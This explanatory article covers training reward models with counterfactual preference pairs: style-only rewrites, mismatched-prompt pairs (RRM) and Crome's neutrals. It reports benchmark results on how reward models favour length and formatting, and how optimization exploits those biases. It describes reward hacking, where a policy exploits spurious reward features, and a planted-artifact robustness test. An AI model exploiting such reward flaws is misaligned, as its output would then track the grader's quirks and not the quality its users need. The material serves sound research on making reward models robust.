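# Style-swapped counterfactual preference pairs for training reward models

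## What is a style-swapped preference pair, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to grade text. It takes a prompt and a response and usually returns a number. It learns from preference pairs, in which a person or another AI system has compared two responses to the same prompt and picked one. The picked response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". A style-swapped preference pair, or style-only pair, is an artificial pair added to this data. Researchers have a language model rewrite a response in another style with the same content, then train the reward model on both versions with a label that gives no extra credit for the change in style. The aim is a reward model that does not rate responses higher just because they are longer, use bullet points or have a flattering tone.

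### Training and using a reward model

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual construction. Engineers copy an existing language model and replace its last layers, the ones that produce words, with a single linear layer that produces one number. Then they fit this model to preference pairs. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, a Bradley-Terry reward model turns two scores into a probability:

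P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt changes none of the probabilities, and a raw score means little on its own.

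Training minimizes the average, over all the pairs, of this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the rejected response leads by two points. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones until doing so no longer reduces the loss. Most of the problems in this subject arise because the formula doesn't include the reason for the annotator's choice.

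A pairwise preference model reads both responses together. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give a language model the prompt followed by response A and response B, and take the probability that its next word is "A" as the probability that A is better. They swap the order at random, since a model can otherwise learn to favor a position. This design is more flexible than Bradley-Terry because it can represent circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X), which a single score per response can't, but it doesn't give each response a score of its own.

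Developers use the reward model in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer updates the language model to favor high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Best-of-N sampling, as defined in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), draws N responses from an unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs with a loss of the Bradley-Terry form. DPO needs no separate reward model, though one can still supply the preference labels.

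All of these favor responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported that too much optimization against a reward model eventually harms the true objective, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derived one way this happens. If the scores of incorrect responses vary widely enough, drawing more samples makes it more likely that an incorrect response gets the top score by chance. A bias that is modest on ordinary text can therefore do real damage once optimization selects for it.

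### Why the labels do not separate quality from style

An artifact is a feature of responses, such as length or bold text, that predicts the label in the data without making the response better. Liu and colleagues focus on "context-free" artifacts, which one could spot without reading the prompt. In their example, if 80% of the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always choosing the longer response.

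Suppose a reward model scores each response as a × quality + b × length, and the chosen response in every training pair is one unit better and one unit longer. The chosen response then leads by a + b. A model with a = 2 and b = 0 rewards only quality, while one with a = 0 and b = 2 rewards only length. Both give the chosen response a two-point lead and have a loss of 0.13, so no number of such pairs will favor one model over the other. Liu and colleagues prove the same point for the case where quality and artifact are perfectly correlated.

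In real data, the better response is not always the longer one. Suppose the better response wins all 100 of 100 pairs but is longer in only 80. In the other 20, its lead is a − b, and those pairs favor quality. Training would learn to reward quality if the labels were clean and quality could be measured exactly, but neither is true in practice. Length is trivial to compute, whereas judging correctness can take knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Annotators also often disagree, which Lambert and colleagues give as the reason for accuracy ceilings of 60 to 70% on older preference datasets. The 20 pairs in which the shorter response wins can therefore look much like noise.

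The actual imbalance is milder than 80%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite a range of 56 to 63% for how often the longer response is the chosen one in open preference datasets. Those figures come from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, who also showed how far a mild imbalance can go. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset with human labels, the scores of an ordinarily trained reward model correlated with length at 0.72. The same group then ran reinforcement learning with a reward that measured nothing except closeness to a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a model trained on the learned reward. (The judges were simulated annotators, which may have a taste for length themselves, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.)

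Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the imbalance from the data by balancing the WebGPT pairs by length. The correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Part of that drop may come from losing a shortcut that also works on the test pairs, but it still suggests that the model had learned little else. Balancing also requires a list of the artifacts in advance, and length is just the easiest to measure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found, for example, that when only one response in a pair used list-style structure, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time.

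A longer answer may contain more information, and a numbered list is often the right way to give instructions. But an artifact such as length or formatting should not raise the score when it is the only thing that has changed.

### Changing one thing at a time

That condition is a counterfactual one, and a counterfactual here is the same response with one thing changed. Two responses that happen to differ in jargon, for example, probably also differ in length and accuracy, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of jargon. The ideal counterfactual described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sets one attribute to a new value, lets the effects of that change follow, and holds fixed everything else that went into producing the response. This can't be done exactly with text, so the paper approximates it by instructing a language model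 (the rewriter) to alter one attribute of the response and disturb the others as little as possible.

The idea appeared in language processing before anyone applied it to reward models. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to edit film reviews so that negative reviews became positive, or the reverse, without needless changes. A classifier of the time trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews but only 55.7% on edited ones. After training on both sets, it scored 81.7% on original reviews and 92.0% on edited ones. In the original data, a film's genre helped predict the verdict. It no longer did once the edited copies were added, because each film then had both a positive and a negative review.

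In a style-only pair, the rewrite should leave the judgment of quality unchanged, whereas the crowd workers changed the content so that the label would flip. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between sensitivity, which concerns edits that alter the meaning, and robustness, which concerns edits that do not.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) soon reported a less encouraging result in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained a model on 8,300 examples from the other half of that project, which concerned whether one sentence follows from another. It did no better on text from new sources than a model trained on 8,300 ordinary examples, and it did worse on test sentences with an irrelevant "not" added. They guessed that the human edits, though meant to remove artifacts, may have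 strengthened an existing link between negation words and the label "contradiction".

### One prompt and three kinds of added pair

Take the prompt "Why does the Moon always show the same side to Earth?" and this plain answer:

The Moon turns on its axis once in the time it takes to go around Earth once, about 27 days. Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until the two periods matched.

For a **style-only pair**, the rewriter keeps the facts and changes the layout:

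The Moon turns on its axis once in about 27 days, the same time it takes to orbit Earth. Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until the two periods matched.

The list version is three words longer and contains no new fact. The training data can label the two versions a tie, which trains the reward model to score them equally, or label the plain answer as better. In the toy model, one version's lead over the other depends only on style, so training on the pair adjusts the weight b directly and does not involve a. Bharadwaj and colleagues build pairs of this type by exaggerating one feature of a response and labeling the exaggerated copy as worse.

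A **mismatched-prompt pair** needs no rewriter. It borrows a response from elsewhere in the dataset, for example an answer to "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?":

> - **Scrape:** Let the wax harden and lift off what you can.
> - **Press:** Cover the rest with brown paper and run a warm iron over it.

Under the Moon prompt, the plain Moon answer should beat this response, even though this response has bold text. Training on that pair teaches the reward model that a response has to fit its prompt. One can also put both versions of the Moon answer under the tablecloth question and label them a tie, since neither answers it. If the reward model still scores the list version higher, the difference must come from its style. Liu and colleagues' robust reward model training uses pairs with responses borrowed from other prompts.

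For a **content-degrading pair**, the rewriter damages the substance and leaves the manner alone:

> The Moon does not turn on its axis at all while it goes around Earth, which takes about 27 days. Earth's gravity stopped its spin completely long ago.

This reads as smoothly as the plain answer and is almost as long, but it is false, because a Moon that did not turn would show Earth all of its sides over a month. The original is labeled "better". The two answers have nearly the same style, so training can reduce the loss only by making the reward model respond to the facts, which in the toy model means increasing a. Srivastava and colleagues combine pairs like this one, pairs in which the rewrite improves a weak answer, and tie-labeled pairs whose prompts are irrelevant.

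The distinction matters because lowering b does not necessarily raise a. A reward model trained only on ties could fit them all by giving every response the same score.

### The benchmarks

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, measures how often a reward model scores a verified better response above a worse one. It has four categories. Chat covers ordinary open-ended questions. Chat Hard covers trick questions and responses that look good but answer a slightly different instruction. Safety tests whether the model scores responses higher when they refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones that sound alarming. Reasoning compares correct code and mathematics with faulty versions.

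*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) is a successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow," which have several equally good answers, and it penalizes reward models for strongly preferring one of those answers over another. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

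reWordBench applies 28 transformations to RewardBench items, among them paraphrases, typing errors and stray punctuation, which should leave the ranking of the two responses intact. It measures how much accuracy drops. One transformation exposed an artifact inside RewardBench itself. In every mathematics item the correct response gave its result in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one gave it under a heading, and when Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%.

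*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of style most directly. It opens with an example in which an existing reward model scored three statements about Schrödinger's cat. A correct statement got 4.48, a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" got 4.47, and a longer copy with the same mistake got 4.66. The benchmark contains 1,327 pairs of responses, one right and one wrong, with each response written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Every style of the right response is compared with every style of the wrong one. The Normal split contains the comparisons where the styles match. In the Easy split the right response has the richer style, and in the Hard split the wrong one does, so a preference for richer style favors the wrong response.

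A reward model indifferent to style would score about the same on all three splits. An ordinary reward model that Wang and colleagues trained in 2026 from Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where chance is 50%. The Hard split is an imperfect test of style bias because its concise responses are summaries. In the chat domain, the right answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the concise style and 351 in detailed plain text, so a reward model may score the longer response higher partly for its extra information rather than its padding.

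## What does a reward model learn from responses paired with the wrong prompt?

In ordinary preference data, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and both are nearly always on topic. A reward model can therefore fit much of the data without using the prompt, by favoring responses that look like good answers in general, which often means long and neatly formatted ones. Mismatched-prompt pairs make this harder by placing responses under prompts they don't answer.

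Liu and colleagues built a training method, robust reward model training (RRM), on this idea and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. In an earlier related project, Contrast Instructions (2023), Lingfeng Shen and colleagues replaced an instruction or a response with a similar one. They found that reward models often judged the results inconsistently, and proposed extra training data to make the judgments more consistent. Liu and colleagues say RRM differs because it combines prompts and responses from across the whole dataset and uses only text already in it. It therefore doesn't need a list of artifacts to remove.

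### The causal graph

Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. The graph contains these quantities:

- X is the prompt, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the two responses.
- S is the contextual signal, meaning how much better one response serves this particular prompt than the other does.
- A is the context-free artifact, which here stands for length, formatting, stock phrases and everything else of that sort taken together.
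- C is the label, which is 1 if the annotator preferred Y₁ and 0 if the annotator preferred Y₂.

The prompt and the responses together affect S, how well the responses serve the prompt. The responses alone affect A, an artifact such as length or formatting. S affects the preference label C, but it is uncertain whether A also affects C directly. If it doesn't, the label depends only on S, and a reward model should ignore the artifact. If it does, length or formatting directly influences the label.

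Ordinary preference data can't always settle this. Leaving out random noise, the proof supposes that the probability of preferring Y₁ is

σ(β_s S + β_a A + α)

where β_s and β_a are the weights on the signal and the artifact, and α is a constant. With no arrow from A to C, β_a is zero. Now suppose that signal and artifact are perfectly correlated, so that A = kS + m for some positive k and some m. Then

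β_s S + α = (β_s − k)S + A + (α − m)

The two sides are equal for every pair, even though the left gives the artifact no weight and the right gives it a weight of 1. As in the previous section's toy model, more data of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and the proposition is only that the two possibilities are "not always distinguishable".

The solution is to create data in which the signal and the artifact vary separately. If there is no arrow from the artifact A to the label C, then the artifact gives no information about the label, either for a fixed pair of responses or among pairs with the same contextual signal. The first claim is nearly trivial for an artifact like length, since fixing two texts also fixes their lengths, but it suggests keeping the two responses and changing the prompt. The artifact then stays the same while the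 correct label can change. The second claim suggests keeping an on-topic response as the winner and varying the off-topic response it beats, so that the artifact changes while the label stays the same.

### Two shuffles and three rules

RRM carries out both operations by shuffling the dataset twice, which gives two copies in different random orders. Lining up these copies with the original gives rows of three unrelated prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. A row might contain the Moon question from the previous section, the question about candle wax on a tablecloth, and a request for bakery names.

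Six responses make 15 pairs, and each pair could go under any of the three prompts, for a total of 45 combinations. RRM keeps only the 15 that use the row's original prompt, here the Moon question. Every example in the dataset serves as the original in turn, so other rows cover the remaining prompts.

A response counts as on topic if it came with the prompt in the original data. The labels then follow from three rules:

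| Responses placed under the Moon prompt | Pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both came with it | 1 | The annotator's original choice wins |
| One came with it, one is borrowed | 8 | The one that came with it wins |
| Both are borrowed | 6 | Tie |

The eight pairs in the middle row match each of the two Moon answers with each of the four borrowed responses. The six tied pairs are all the possible pairings of those four responses with each other. Together they add 14 pairs to the original one without any extra annotation.

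The Moon answer that the annotator rejected wins four of the eight mismatched pairs that have a winner. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that a rejected response is usually still acceptable, because a language model typically wrote it for that prompt. A poor explanation of the Moon's rotation is a better answer to the Moon question than excellent advice about candle wax. The argument is weaker when the annotator rejected a response for being harmful or plainly false.

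### How the artifacts balance out

The reason for using both chosen and rejected responses becomes clear from working out the balance by hand. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 60% of the original pairs, which is about the rate in the data that Liu and colleagues used. Now take the eight mismatched pairs with a winner:

- In two of them a chosen response beats a borrowed chosen response. Both come from the same population, so the winner is longer half the time.
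- In two a rejected response beats a borrowed rejected response, and again the winner is longer half the time.
- In two a chosen response beats a borrowed rejected response. The winner is longer with some probability q, presumably above 50%.
- In two a rejected response beats a borrowed chosen response, and the winner is longer with probability 1 − q.

Ignoring pairs of equal length, the expected number of pairs with a longer winner is therefore 1 + 1 + 2q + 2(1 − q) = 4 out of 8, whatever q is. Adding the original pair gives 4.6 out of 9, or about 51%, compared with 60% for the original pairs alone.

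The same cancellation happens for artifacts other than length, such as bold text, emoji, a cheerful opening or a habit that nobody has noticed, because the on-topic responses and the borrowed ones come from the same mixture of chosen and rejected text. This is the main advantage of RRM over methods that deal with one named artifact. For example, ODIN, an earlier method by Lichang Chen and colleagues, splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and trains the quality part to be uncorrelated with length, so its training requires the length of each response as an input.

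It is still only the overall balance that changes. Among the original pairs, the chosen response is longer exactly as often as before.

### The experiment

Liu and colleagues trained pairwise preference models from Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, starting with a public mixture of 700,000 preference pairs from eight sources. The largest source was UltraFeedback, a general collection of AI-labeled comparisons whose chosen responses were longer on average.

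Adding 14 new pairs for every original one would have produced 9.8 million, most of them too easy to be useful, because it is easy to tell an answer about the Moon from one about candle wax. So they first trained an ordinary reward model on the original pairs, ran it on a random half of the new ones, and kept only those where the model's probability was off by at least 0.2. The correct value was 1 or 0 for a pair with a winner and 0.5 for a tie. They therefore kept a pair with a winner if the model gave the on-topic response a probability of 80% or less, and a tied pair if it gave either response 70% or more.

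The final dataset contained 2.4 million pairs, so about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million pairs checked were added, or roughly a third. This is a high failure rate for such an easy task, and it supports the suspicion that the ordinary model relied on the prompt less than it should. Liu and colleagues then trained a second model, RRM, from Gemma-2-9b-it on the larger dataset, with the same settings and for one pass. RRM therefore had about 3.4 times as many training steps as the ordinary model, so the comparison doesn't hold the amount of training fixed. This may matter little, since they report that one pass worked best for reward model training.

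On RewardBench the accuracies were as follows:

| Category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

The average rose by 3.5 points, mostly because of Chat Hard, where the ordinary model was close to chance and RRM scored 14 points higher. Reasoning fell by 4 points. Reward models built on the smaller Gemma-2-2b-it showed a similar but weaker pattern. Chat Hard rose from 42.54% to 49.01%, Reasoning fell from 72.30% to 70.08%, and the average rose from 71.01% to 72.25%.

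The effect on generated text was larger. Liu and colleagues used the reward models to select responses or train a model, and compared the results with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge picks the better of two answers. The judge tends to favor long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to adjust for length. For DPO, Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five responses to each prompt, the reward model compared them all, and the best and worst became a training pair.

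| Method | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
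| DPO | RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| DPO | RRM without tied pairs | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

With DPO, using RRM instead of the ordinary reward model raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2. The length-controlled gain is larger because that measure adjusts for answer length, and the model trained with RRM wrote answers 29% shorter. Training with ODIN produced even shorter answers, but the raw win rate was lower than with the ordinary reward model. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded out of ten, the DPO scores were 7.27 with the ordinary reward model, 8.31 with RRM and 8.39 with ODIN.

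The last row of the table, which leaves out all the tied pairs, is the most informative about the method. Removing them changed the average length by one character and the length-controlled win rate by less than a point. On MT-Bench, the version without ties did a little better, at 8.44. These differences may be noise, since they are small and the comparison has no error bars. RRM does about as well on these measures with only the pairs in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one.

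### A shortcut that fits every added pair

In their second proposition, Liu and colleagues claim that training on the original and added pairs leaves no arrow from the artifact to the label. They argue by contradiction. If such an arrow existed, the label would depend on the artifact even for a fixed pair of responses or a fixed contextual signal, which would contradict how they constructed the added pairs.

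But this independence is built only into the added pairs, and each of those contains at least one off-topic response. A reward model could check whether each response is on topic and, if both are, prefer the longer one. For example, it could give every off-topic response 0 and every on-topic response 10 points plus one point per hundred words. A 50-word answer to the Moon question would then get 10.5, a 350-word answer would get 13.5, and advice about candle wax would get 0 at any length.

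This model gives an on-topic response more than a 99.99% chance of beating an off-topic one, whatever their lengths, and gives two off-topic responses exactly 50% each. It therefore fits all 14 added pairs almost perfectly. But when two on-topic responses differ by 300 words, it gives the longer one a 95% chance of being better. Only the original pairs could count against this, and the longer response wins in 60% of them, so they would reduce the preference for length without removing it.

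Moreover, when a reward model is in use, nearly all the responses it compares are on-topic. A language model that writes 64 answers to the Moon question will rarely write one about candle wax. A reward model that learned the two-step rule would rank those 64 answers by length, and best-of-N or reinforcement learning would exploit that as before.

The proposition holds under the stronger assumption that an artifact has the same influence in every comparison. Suppose the score has the form 10 × relevance + b × length, with length in hundreds of words and the same weight b for all responses. Two off-topic responses that differ by 300 words then differ by 3b points, and the tie label penalizes any b other than zero. Since b is shared, lowering it for off-topic text also lowers it for on-topic text. The formula in the proof about ordinary data has this additive form. But an arrow in a causal graph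 can also represent an influence that operates only in some circumstances, and a neural network can learn such an influence.

Srivastava and colleagues describe this conditional behavior in an appendix, but as a benefit. Their method, Crome, uses a variant of the tied pairs called **irrelevant query neutrals**. They make each one by moving an existing pair of responses to an unrelated prompt and labeling the pair a tie. They write that if a reward model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, the ties teach it that bullet points "should be rewarded only if the content of the answer is relevant". This is the two-step rule with bullet points in place of length. A reward model that followed it would still score a bulleted answer to the Moon question higher than a plain one with the same facts.

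In one example from Srivastava and colleagues, the original prompt asks about the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher. The two answers list nearly the same themes at different lengths. The new prompt asks how programming differs between RS232 and RS485, two standards for serial communication. Neither answer helps with the new question, so they tie.

RRM already contains pairs of this kind. Two of its six tied pairs consist of a chosen and a rejected response from the same prompt, and the other four combine responses from different prompts. Crome also takes pairs in which a language model has improved or damaged one of the responses and places them under unrelated prompts. Such rewrites tend to bring unintended changes, such as making an explanation longer as well as clearer. Under an unrelated prompt, neither the added clarity nor the added length should matter, so the tie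 applies to both. Crome's ties therefore cover a wider range of stylistic differences, but both responses are still off topic, and the two-step rule fits these pairs as well as it fits RRM's.

Only pairs in which both responses are on topic can provide evidence against the rule. Srivastava and colleagues make a related criticism of RRM's pairs with a winner. In their view, contrasting relevant with irrelevant responses gives a reward model a baseline grasp of relevance, but the model needs pairs that isolate a single attribute to learn to distinguish two relevant answers that differ only in that attribute.

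### Why the method helps all the same

RRM's best-of-N results indicate that it did not produce a pure two-step model. The candidates were Gemma's own answers to the benchmark's prompts, so presumably almost all were on topic, yet the answers RRM selected were about 40% shorter than those the ordinary reward model selected. The preference for length among on-topic answers must have weakened considerably, though it may not have vanished. Liu and colleagues don't report the candidates' average length before selection, so we can't tell whether 1,770 characters is neutral.

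A test with a planted artifact supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the beginning of a random 10% of the chosen responses and to none of the rejected ones, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data. In the original pairs, a response with this opening always wins. In the mismatched pairs that have a winner, borrowed responses with the opening lose. Across the original pair and the eight mismatched pairs with a winner, when exactly one response has the opening, that response wins only about 56% of the time before filtering.

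They then sampled 8 or 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, added the same words to the start of a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them, and had each reward model pick the best. A model that ignored the added words would pick responses containing them about as often as they occur. RRM picked those responses less often than the ordinary model did. The result was the same when the planted feature was an emoji at the end of chosen responses, in data where some chosen responses were also in bold. A pure two-step model would have failed these tests, because whenever only one of two on-topic responses in the original data has the planted feature, that response is the chosen one.

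The probable explanation is that a reward model applies the same stylistic preferences to on-topic and off-topic text. It starts from a language model that can already detect length or bold text on any subject, and training adjusts how much these features count toward the score. When a short on-topic response is preferred to a long off-topic one, training can reduce the loss by giving relevance more weight or length less. It most likely does some of both, and the reduced weight on length carries over to comparisons between on-topic responses. Once relevance alone gives the on-topic response a ten-point lead, however, the loss on such a pair is almost zero, so training on it barely changes any remaining preference for length.

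The tied pairs should be better at removing the remainder, since relevance can't account for any difference between two off-topic responses, so it is surprising that dropping them had so little effect. The filter may partly explain this, because its selection depends on style. If the ordinary model rewards length, the mismatched pairs it gets wrong will tend to be those where the on-topic response is short and the borrowed one is long. Keeping only those pairs produces data in which the shorter response is usually the preferred one.

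The length statistics fit this account. Without the filter, the arithmetic predicts that winners would still be slightly longer than losers on average, because the eight mismatched pairs cancel out and the original pair does not. In the final data Liu and colleagues found the opposite, with the chosen responses shorter on average. The filter thus seems to push against whatever artifacts the ordinary model has learned, without anyone having to name them. (It also concentrates any wrong labels among the added pairs, since a model that is right will disagree with them.)

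Another reason, less related to style, is that a reward model that has learned to use the prompt can also measure quality better in the original pairs. On-topic responses still differ in how closely they follow the prompt, and a model that can detect these differences has less need to use length as a proxy for quality. The gain on Chat Hard supports this explanation, because many of the wrong responses there answer a slightly different instruction. The training pairs contained only crude mismatches, such as the Moon and candle wax, so the model must have generalized from these to much finer ones.

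This also means the Chat Hard gain is weak evidence about style. A two-step model would be good at spotting answers to the wrong instruction but could still prefer the longer of two correct answers. When Srivastava and colleagues later retrained RRM on other data, its largest gain on RewardBench 2 was in the Focus domain, which tests whether answers stay on topic. However, answers written after DPO were slightly longer with RRM than with an ordinary reward model.

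The carry-over from off-topic to on-topic text may also be responsible for the losses. In the causal graph, anything one can judge without seeing the prompt counts as an artifact, including things that matter, such as whether the arithmetic is correct. A tied pair can put a correct and an incorrect solution under an unrelated prompt and train the model to score them equally, and a mismatched pair can make an incorrect solution the winner because it is on topic. If training on such pairs reduces the weight on length everywhere, it could also reduce the weight on correctness. That would fit the four-point drop in Reasoning, although no experiment has isolated the cause. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that context-free artifacts affect mathematics and code less, which would better explain why Reasoning didn't improve than why it dropped.

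They do raise the same problem for safety. A response should be safe whatever the prompt, but their rules label a safe and an unsafe response a tie when neither is on topic, and can label an unsafe response the winner over a harmless one written for another prompt. They propose removing added pairs whose winner gets a low score from a separate safety model, or having an AI system check the pairs against written rules on safety, style and factuality. In their own tests, though, the Safety score rose by 5 points for the larger reward model and stayed level for the smaller one.

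## How are responses rewritten so that only the style changes?

Researchers have to rewrite an answer to get two on-topic answers that differ only in style, because borrowed responses never provide such a pair. A fixed rule keeps the answer's words intact but can make only a few kinds of change. A language model can change nearly any aspect of style, but it usually changes something else too.

### Rules and mechanical transformations

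The most controlled rewriter is a short program that applies a rule to a finished response, such as deleting the Markdown symbols, bolding the first words of each paragraph, starting every sentence on a new line with a hyphen, or adding a fixed phrase at the beginning. RRM's test planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in this last way.

Simple rules can change the formatting while leaving the sentences alone, so the facts stay the same and the side effects are easy to predict. For example, deleting every asterisk also breaks a line of code that multiplies two numbers. The larger drawback is that the results look artificial. Putting a hyphen before every sentence doesn't produce a list like one a person would write, so a reward model could learn to ignore such lists and still favor well-made ones. Simple rules also can't make an answer more flattering or less technical.

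The transformations in reWordBench are also mostly mechanical, but many change the text more. Some use templates, which put ten quotation marks on each side of the text, add spaces around punctuation, or append "and true is true" five times. Others imitate everyday noise by swapping neighboring letters in half the words, deleting a random word, translating the text into Spanish and back five times, or converting it to speech and transcribing the recording. A third group applies to particular subjects, such as programming, where one transformation adds the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of an incorrect one.

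Many of these changes make a response worse, so Wu and colleagues test only the ranking and usually apply the same change to both responses. Wrapping both responses in quotation marks, for example, may lower the scores they deserve but should not change their ranking.

Even a mechanical change can damage content, as when deleting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. For word deletion and the two round trips, Wu and colleagues accept a result only if a program scores its similarity in meaning to the original at 0.7 or higher, where identical texts score 1.

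### Telling a language model to change one attribute

Here the input is the user's question, a response and an instruction naming one attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave GPT-4o these instructions, in substance:

| Attribute | To add it | To remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Make the response longer and change nothing else | Make it shorter and change nothing else |
| Structure | Make it more structured and change nothing else | (see below) |
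| Jargon | Use specialist terms and advanced jargon for technically proficient readers | Replace technical terms with everyday language |
| Vagueness | Touch on many aspects of the topic without giving detail on any | Be concrete, and go deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length |
| Sycophancy | Validate the user's view and mirror their language, without going over the top | Remove language that does this |

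The removal prompts are for double rewriting, which corrects for the rewriter's tendencies and is explained in a later section. The paper's prompt for removing structure is identical to the one for removing sycophancy, presumably because of a printing mistake.

Only the length and structure prompts tell GPT-4o to change nothing else, but changing only the length may not be possible. In the paper's sample pair, the original ten-word sentence says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The 41-word version adds jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol. It also weakens "improves" to "may experience enhanced".

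The jargon sample also changes the content. It replaces "Helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" with a statement about the breakdown of fat cells, which is harder to read but also makes a new claim. The vagueness prompt is an explicit instruction to give less detail, so it changes the content by design.

### Free paraphrase

A language model given a paraphrase prompt has to restate a text in other words. The prompt doesn't specify which features of the style to change, so that depends on the model.

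Paraphrasing can change one response in a pair more than the other. In one example from reWordBench, the prompt asks for two ocean animals. The paraphrase of the chosen response, "Dolphin and shark," only reverses the order of the animals. The rejected response lists sharks, whales and dolphins in eight words, and its paraphrase uses 14. The meaning hardly changes, but the length gap between the responses grows from five words to 11.

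In Crome, Srivastava and colleagues tried paraphrases as tied pairs, hoping to vary superficial features while keeping the substance. However, they prompted the language model to paraphrase "while maintaining the style". The resulting pairs differ in wording but probably vary little in length, layout or tone, which the reward model needs to learn to ignore.

Wu and colleagues propose paraphrases as a training remedy. During training they add a penalty whenever the reward model gives a text and its paraphrase different scores, which has the same aim as a tie label. They compare this regularized model with a standard one and with one that has ordinary data augmentation, meaning that the paraphrases serve as extra training examples. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original RewardBench items, followed by its accuracy on the transformed ones:

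| Category | Standard | Data augmentation | Regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The regularized model loses the least accuracy in every category, partly because it starts 1.7 to 5.7 points lower. In Safety, it is also less accurate than the standard model on the transformed items, so its smaller drop there isn't an improvement.

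The gains on Chat Hard came almost entirely from transformations that the model had not trained on. Its drop on paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while its drop on the other transformations shrank from 17.1 to 8.9. The penalty seems to have made the model less sensitive to surface changes in general. When Wu and colleagues used the reward models for alignment, outputs obtained using the regularized model beat those obtained using the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons.

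### Moving the content and keeping the style

Crome's **causally aligned neutrals** reverse the usual procedure. The rewriter takes the rejected answer and gives it the content of the chosen answer, and the pair then gets a tie label. Suppose the plain Moon answer is the chosen one and the rejected answer is "Great question! The Moon is just locked onto us!" The rewrite might be:

> Great question! The Moon turns once every trip around Earth, about 27 days, because Earth's gravity slowed its spin until the two matched!

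Because the difference in style comes from two real responses, it should resemble the differences in ordinary preference data more closely than one a rewriter would invent.

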